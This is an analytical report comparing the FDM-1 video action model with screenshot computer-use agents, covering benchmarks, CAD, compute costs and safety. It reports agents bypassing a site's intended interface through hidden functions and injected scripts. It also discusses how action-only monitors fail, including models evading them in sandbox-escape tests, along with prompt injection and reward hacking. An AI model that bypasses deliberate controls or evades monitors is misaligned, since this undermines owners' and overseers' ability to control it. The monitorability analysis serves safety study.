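Six OSWorld 2.0 tasks involve what XLANG calls streaming interaction, in which the screen changes between the screenshot and the action. In one, the agent has to book a hotel while an advertisement drifts around the page. The agent finds the ad's close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks.

| Model | Partial credit, streaming tasks | Full completion, streaming tasks | Partial credit, all tasks |
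|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.1% | 33.3% | 49.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 6.4% | 0% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7% | 0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |

Surprisingly, GPT-5.5 did better on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole. But at least two of its successes don't show that it can react to a moving screen, because it used code to avoid having to. In the hotel task, it read the website's code and called a hidden function that opened the checkout page. In a browser game about a running dinosaur, it inserted a script that scanned the picture and pressed the keys.

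Claude Opus 4.7 got past the moving advertisement and reached the checkout, according to XLANG's own analysis, so XLANG's description of some streaming tasks as "structurally impossible" for screenshot agents is too strong. Because there are only six tasks, one lucky click can also change a model's completion rate by 17 points.

The same weakness makes some tasks that are easy for people hard for agents. Of the tasks a skilled person can finish in under half an hour, 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. XLANG attributes this mainly to moving screens and to checking edited images and video.

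In another ten tasks, the agent receives new information while it works. In one, a manager raises a budget limit and changes the approved supplier after the agent has begun filling in a purchase form. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed 30% of these tasks. Continuous video might help an agent notice the new information, but the agent would still have to work out which of its earlier entries were now wrong.

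### Updating a click before sending it

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) separated slow reactions from poor judgement by giving an agent the same changing images under two conditions. The agent succeeded 96% of the time when the opportunity to respond stayed open until it acted, and 29% of the time when the opportunity could expire. It usually chose the right action but took it too late.

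Updating a target's position just before the click can also compensate for a slow model. In another test, an agent had to click a balloon drifting at 4, 8 or 16 pixels per second. At the highest speed, the balloon moves 80 pixels during five seconds of thinking. The agent missed every time when it clicked the original position. When a small program replaced that position with the latest one just before the click, the agent hit the balloon every time, although the model took just as long to think.

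This counts against the idea that only a model trained on video can handle movement. However, in Chen and Wang's tasks, the right response usually stays the same and only a position or value changes. Rotating a 3D object requires a new decision after each small movement, so correcting one pair of coordinates at the end would not be enough.

Other groups have added continuous observation to existing agents. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that records images and sound between an agent's steps. A check for changed pixels takes less than a millisecond, and a small image model takes about 7 milliseconds to process each changed frame. The agent can therefore learn what happened while it was thinking, without fully processing every frame.

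### Tasks that require watching a video

Standard Intelligence's criticism is strongest for tasks where timing matters. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent had to recreate a finished video in an editing program. It extracted still frames, which showed what appeared in the video but not how long each transition lasted or how fast the text moved. A model that receives every frame has this information if its encoder preserves it.

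In another task, the agent had to draw black boxes over every spider in a 19-second video game clip. It looked at sampled frames, estimated where the spiders were and wrote a script to draw the boxes. One box was on the wrong side of the picture, and others covered too much of the background. The result earned 69% of the credit.

On the 30 tasks that involve editing images, sound, video or 3D objects, GPT-5.5 earned 47.0% partial credit and completed 6.7% of them. Some of these failures have little to do with frame rate, because an agent that watches all 1,158 frames of the spider clip still has to recognise a spider and draw the box in the right place.

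### Designing parts by code or by mouse

CAD is the best area for comparing the two approaches, because Standard Intelligence demonstrated FDM-1 on it and also cited it as an example of what screenshot agents cannot do. VLMs have made rapid progress in CAD, but mostly by writing code.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BenchCAD*, collected 17,900 programs that define industrial parts, such as springs, drills and gears. The programs use CadQuery, a Python library that builds solid shapes from commands and dimensions. The benchmark has four kinds of task:

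- writing a program from pictures of a part
- answering questions about a part from pictures
- answering questions about a part from its program
- changing an existing program according to a written instruction

None of them requires a mouse or any CAD software with windows and menus.

To score a shape, Zhang and colleagues divide the volume that it shares with the correct shape by the total volume that the two cover together. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match. For editing tasks, they measure how much of the remaining difference the model removed:

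score = (IoU_new − IoU_old) / (1 − IoU_old)

If the old part already has an IoU of 0.90 with the target and the edited part reaches 0.95, the score is 0.5. Without this adjustment, a model that changed nothing would score 0.90. Scores below zero count as zero.

In May 2026, models often got the overall shape right but the engineering details wrong. The best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a combined score of 0.318 for writing programs from pictures. By September, OpenAI reported 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% on a version of the test with three modifications. OpenAI doesn't state which of the four kinds of task its figures cover, so they aren't directly comparable with the May score.

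Code is usually the better method for making a part with known dimensions. An engineer can alter a gear by changing one number, and the program will produce the same result every time. FDM-1 made its gear in Blender, which also accepts Python scripts, but the result had only a gear's outline. Zhang and colleagues consider that insufficient without properly constructed teeth.

Agents that build CAD models by writing code can still get the dimensions wrong. In an OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent had to rebuild a bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. It spent 202 steps writing scripts in the program's Python console and comparing the result with a photograph. The holes and overall size were mostly right, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the agent earned 35% of the credit. The agent had trouble turning the drawing into a consistent set of dimensions,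 which better mouse control would not have fixed.

A mouse is still useful when a designer works by eye, as in sculpting a character's face, or when a program has no scripting interface. It is also a natural way to point at one edge of a complicated model that someone else built. BenchCAD tests none of these uses, so its results weaken the case for FDM-1 much more in mechanical design than in animation or digital sculpture.

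### What each approach does best

The main argument for screenshot agents is that most office software does not change until the user acts, so an agent filling in a form can spend six seconds reading the instructions, comparing documents or writing a script. These agents also accept requests in plain language.

"Screenshot agent" is now a slightly misleading name for some of these agents. XLANG judged that GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or direct calls to other software in 71% of tasks. Working this way saves time but can bypass controls that the software's owner added deliberately, as in the hotel task. Of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a third bypassed the visible interface in some way.

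FDM-1's approach makes most sense for games, fine dragging, video editing and programs that agents can't control with code. Its value depends on how much computer work needs continuous control. Only 6 of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks involve streaming interaction, but 45 require precise positioning or timing. XLANG chose the tasks to cover a range of difficulties, so these counts don't measure how common such work is.

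### Pairing a reasoning model with a fast one

In the hotel task, a language model could decide to close the advertisement and leave a fast model to follow the button and click it. The language model could then compare rooms without tracking anything on the screen.

Su and colleagues tested a modest version of this. Their fast model, which has only 0.8 billion parameters, monitors the screen and answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the page is still loading. It never chooses an action. Simple rules use its answers to interrupt the large model, cancel an outdated click or signal to the agent that the screen is ready.

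On 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks, this cut the time spent on anything other than reasoning by 33%, with about the same success rate. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, or about two more tasks. The small gain suggests that timing was only one of the agent's problems. The gain may also have been small because the fast model could stop a bad click but not steer the mouse.

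FDM-1 could take over the steering, but it would first need instruction tuning, because recording a demonstration for every small movement would defeat the purpose of using it. According to TBPN Digest, however, Standard Intelligence presented its action model as a capability separate from the tools that language models call.

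## The company's plans for scale, products and safety

Standard Intelligence's main plan for FDM-1 is to train larger versions. On 30 April 2026, the company announced a $75 million funding round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Spark Capital. SiliconANGLE reports that the company will spend the money on computing capacity. Individual backers include Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's computer vision work, and Milan Kovac, who ran Tesla's humanoid robot programme.

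Sequoia Capital compares FDM-1's training to that of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which learned from large amounts of video recorded by customers' cars. The comparison leaves out that Tesla's cars also record how the driver steers and brakes, while most of Standard Intelligence's video has no record of what the user pressed, so the company had to infer it.

### Whether computing power is now the limit

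Standard Intelligence says that its early results moved computer use "from a data-constrained regime to a compute-constrained one". This means that developers are no longer limited by a shortage of useful new training examples, but by the computing power needed to train on the examples they have. The company says its new funding allows "several orders of magnitude" more compute, with each order being a factor of ten.

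The best evidence for this claim would be a published scaling curve. To make one, the company would train models of several sizes on different amounts of video and plot their performance against the compute used. If the claim is right, performance should keep rising with compute, while adding new video at the same compute should make little difference. Dyna Robotics published a curve of this kind for its robot model.

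Standard Intelligence has published only the six charts from its internal tests. They show that the contractor recordings ran out and the internet video didn't, which supports half of the claim. But the company hasn't disclosed the size of the models or the compute used for each point, so outsiders can't use the charts to predict what a larger run would achieve.

A rough calculation shows how far the money might go. The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a transformer is

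C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The full 11-million-hour collection comes to about 6.6 trillion video tokens. The table assumes that an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour.

| Model size | H100-hours for one pass through the collection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 27,500 | $83,000 |
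| 10 billion parameters | 275,000 | $830,000 |
| 100 billion parameters | 2.75 million | $8.3 million |

These are minimum costs, because the formula leaves out the video encoder, the labelling, and the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. That comparison can take more compute than everything else when the context window holds hundreds of thousands of tokens. Even so, $75 million would pay for 25 million H100-hours, probably enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters on all the company's data.

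The same figures suggest that FDM-1 was a fairly small training run. If $75 million can pay for a run a thousand times larger, FDM-1 cost at most about $75,000 to train. That would be enough to train a model with a billion parameters on the whole collection roughly once, or one with 10 billion parameters on a tenth of it. This is only a guess, because the company may have used "several orders of magnitude" loosely.

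Data could also become the limit again. Developers of language models have generally found it best to scale model size and data by about the same factor, so a thousandfold increase in compute calls for about 32 times as much data. If FDM-1 trained on a tenth of the collection, a run with a thousand times the compute would need about 35 million hours of video. Standard Intelligence would then have to collect more video, train repeatedly on what it has, or use more of the compute for a bigger model.

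Data is probably already the limit for some skills. More compute won't teach the model a shortcut that the labelling network regularly misses, and it won't make videos of bookkeeping less scarce. The claim is most convincing for work that people film often, such as 3D design and gaming.

### A Tab key for the next minute of work

Pandey described the company's product plans in the interview that TBPN Digest summarised. The first is CAD automation. A mechanical engineer would press a key and the model would take over a repetitive job, such as extruding gear teeth. The second is a "tab" model for any program. The name comes from the code editor Cursor, which suggests a programmer's next edit and makes it when they press Tab. Standard Intelligence's version would continue the user's work for 5, 10 or 60 seconds. Agents that accept requests in plain language would come later.

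The two Tab products suit a model that can't follow written instructions, because the user's recent work serves as the prompt. Someone who has rounded three corners of a part could press Tab and let the model round the fourth. They would be watching, so they could stop the model.

Cursor shows its suggestion before the programmer accepts it, though, while an action model changes the document as it works. The user can undo a bad extrusion in a drawing, but not a sent message. The company could run the model on a copy of the computer first and show the user the result, which would be easier on its own virtual machines than on a customer's laptop. Longer completions are also riskier, because they give the model more chances to make a serious mistake.

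FDM-1 could be cheap to run. In the company's tests, one H100 was enough to control 42 machines, which comes to about 7 cents per machine per hour if the H100 costs $3 an hour. Real use might cost more, since the tests were short and a person's working session could fill much more of the context window.

To continue someone's work, the model needs video of their screen from before they press Tab, so the product would have to capture the screen almost continuously. Unless the model ran on the customer's own computer, that video would go to a server, which would need better security than the company's training cluster.

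On Hacker News, the team also said it would eventually add sound. A member of Standard Intelligence wrote that, in the long term, the model should have all the inputs and outputs a person has, except perhaps generating video for video calls.

### What has appeared since the announcement

As of early December 2026, the company does not seem to have released any of these products to the public. There is no sign of the API or licensing that the team hoped to offer, or of a successor to FDM-1. In February, the team told Hacker News readers that it hoped to update them after scaling up in the next month or two. The April funding post refers to an "FDM model series", so the company still planned further models then. It may be training one or working with customers privately.

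The team also said in February that an alignment post was "dropping soon", but it doesn't seem to have appeared either. The closest thing is one paragraph in the funding post.

### Aligning models that keep learning

Standard Intelligence expects artificial general intelligence "likely within the next decade". The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The company's long-term aim is to build what it calls aligned general learners, where "aligned" means that they pursue the goals their developers intend. These models would learn new skills by exploring unfamiliar environments, much as a person learns a new program by trying things out.

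The company believes that current alignment techniques are "insufficient to predictably and safely steer" a model that learns as well as a human. It doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that developers train and test a model's behaviour before releasing it, and those tests are less informative if the model keeps learning afterwards. For example, an agent that has learned to ask before deleting files might discover by trial and error that a sync command in a new program removes them without a separate deletion step. Nobody would have tested whether it asks before using that command.

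Standard Intelligence says it is studying small versions of this problem in controlled environments, but it has published no experiments. One possible experiment would be to train a small agent to obey a rule in several simple games, let it learn new games by itself, and measure how often it still obeyed. Repeating this with different training methods would take little compute. It is harder to know whether the results would apply to a much larger model.

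The company is working towards the kind of model that it says nobody can yet steer safely. It hasn't disclosed how it will divide the $75 million between capabilities and alignment, or what findings would make it delay a model.

SiliconANGLE reports that the company also plans safety guardrails for computer-use models, though the funding post doesn't mention these guardrails. They would matter sooner, since FDM-1 has not been shown to learn new skills by exploring.

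### Overseeing a model that writes no reasoning

FDM-1 acts without a written chain of thought, which makes its actions harder to interpret. If a screenshot agent changed the bank account number on an invoice, the agent's written reasoning might include that the new number came from a supplier's email, and a reviewer could then check whether the email was genuine. If FDM-1 made the same change, a recording would show the digits changing, and perhaps the email a minute earlier, but not whether the model had relied on the email or misread the old number.

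The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research organisation, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing both its actions and its reasoning text. The institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

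*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning rewards a model for its final answer and usually doesn't reward or punish the reasoning directly. This is partly why reasoning text is useful, since it may reveal things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors with only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the conference version of the study, reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. FDM-1 would give a monitor only actions and final outputs, with no chain of thought to read.

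In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker recalls that ten years earlier, agents seemed likely to be black-box networks of this kind, which people could supervise only through their behaviour. The speaker considers it lucky that developers ended up with models that reason in natural language instead.

But that advantage is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the UK AISI post, found that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links part of this weakening to pretraining. Models that predicted text better were also better at solving problems without writing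 any reasoning. If video models follow the same pattern, a larger FDM would be able to do more planning that nobody can read.

All of these studies tested language models, and FDM-1 is probably much less capable of elaborate planning. It has no private text in which to work out a long plan, so it would have to type any notes into a document, where a monitor could read them.

### Watching and replaying the screen

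FDM-1's actions are unusually easy to record because they are all key presses, scrolls or mouse events. A complete log is small, and a reviewer can play it back alongside the screen. The model can't bypass the visible interface by calling a hidden function or an outside tool, as some screenshot agents do. It could still open a terminal and type a command, but the recording would include both the command and the keystrokes.

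Forking would also let investigators test explanations. In the invoice example, they could restore the computer and the model's context to the point before the change, remove the email, and run the model a hundred times. If the model almost never changed the number without the email, the email was probably the cause. This test could also be useful for other agents, whose written explanations may be wrong or incomplete.

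Replays are most useful for reviewing actions afterwards, but many monitors have to stop an action before it does harm. A monitor that took five seconds to judge the screen would be 150 frames behind FDM-1. Pausing the model before a few kinds of action, such as making payments or sending messages, would be more practical, but software first has to recognise those actions. A text command might name the recipient and the amount, but a mouse click gives only a position on the screen, so the monitor has to work out from the image what is there.

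UK AISI's tests also suggest that monitoring only a model's actions is risky. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did.

OpenAI mentions a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as another possible basis for monitoring. Standard Intelligence told a Hacker News reader that it was looking into more interpretability work (research on what those numbers represent) as it scaled up. It hasn't published any such research for FDM-1.

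### Copying harmful behaviour

FDM-1 learned to continue whatever people did in its training videos, and the company hasn't described any filtering for harmful content. The millions of hours of public recordings probably include people cheating in games, installing pirated software and demonstrating hacking tools. Learning to continue recordings doesn't separate these activities from ordinary work, so if the screen looks like the start of such a video, the model is most likely to produce the actions that followed in the recordings.

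FDM-1 may also copy people's careless behaviour, such as clicking a fake download button or dismissing a security warning without reading it. A screenshot agent can fall for written instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. FDM-1 should be less vulnerable to this attack because it hasn't learned to follow instructions, but a page designed to fool a person might also fool a model that imitates people.

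Developers usually teach a language model to refuse by training it on examples of declining harmful requests. FDM-1 doesn't take requests, and Standard Intelligence has described no way for it to refuse. The model could refuse by doing nothing or closing the window, but people rarely stop halfway through a task because it is harmful, so the recordings contain few examples of this. Instruction tuning would be a natural time to add refusals, but it would also make the model easier to misuse, since an attacker could then state a goal instead of demonstrating it.

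One Hacker News reader asked whether FDM-1 could defeat CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to block automated visitors, but nobody in the thread answered. Some CAPTCHAs track cursor movement, so a model trained on human mouse movements might pass more easily than a program that jumps straight to each button.

For now, the strongest protection against misuse is that outsiders can't use the model. TBPN Digest describes the planned tab model as "released to open use", which could mean a public hosted product or downloadable weights. The company could block certain programs and suspend abusive accounts if it hosted the model, but not once people had copied the weights.

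### Bug-finding for defenders and attackers

Standard Intelligence demonstrated on a mock bank that its model can find bugs by exploring an app. This ability could, for example, help a bank fix a faulty transfer screen before release, but it could also help a criminal use the same fault to steal money.

The bank has some advantages over an attacker when the service is online. It can copy the whole system, including the servers, and run thousands of tests from any point. An attacker can copy their own desktop but not the bank's servers, so they would have to explore the live site, where thousands of strange sessions might attract attention. If anyone can download the software, an attacker can test a private copy as freely as the developer.

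The evidence does not fully support SiliconANGLE's claim that FDM-1 can scan software for vulnerabilities. Many bugs have no security consequences, and FDM-1 has not been shown to recognise the ones that do or to exploit them.

### Imitation as a starting point

Imitation may nevertheless be a safer starting point than reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score, including tricks that satisfy the scoring program without doing the job. FDM-1's training has no score for finishing a task, so nothing in it rewards shortcuts that people don't use. A supervisor who knows the work can often tell when the model's behaviour is unusual.

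The benefit depends on the people being imitated, and it could disappear with further training. Standard Intelligence expects "superhuman performance on general computer tasks", comparable to what language models have achieved in coding. Imitation can remove some human slips, but it does little to help a model find better methods than those in its videos. Language models became good at coding partly through reinforcement learning on programs that a computer could check.

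Standard Intelligence already has much of what it would need to do the same, since its virtual machines can run a million attempts an hour. It hasn't announced such training for FDM-1, but the funding post calls for models that actively explore and build skills in new environments. A model trained that way would no longer be limited to what people did in the recordings.
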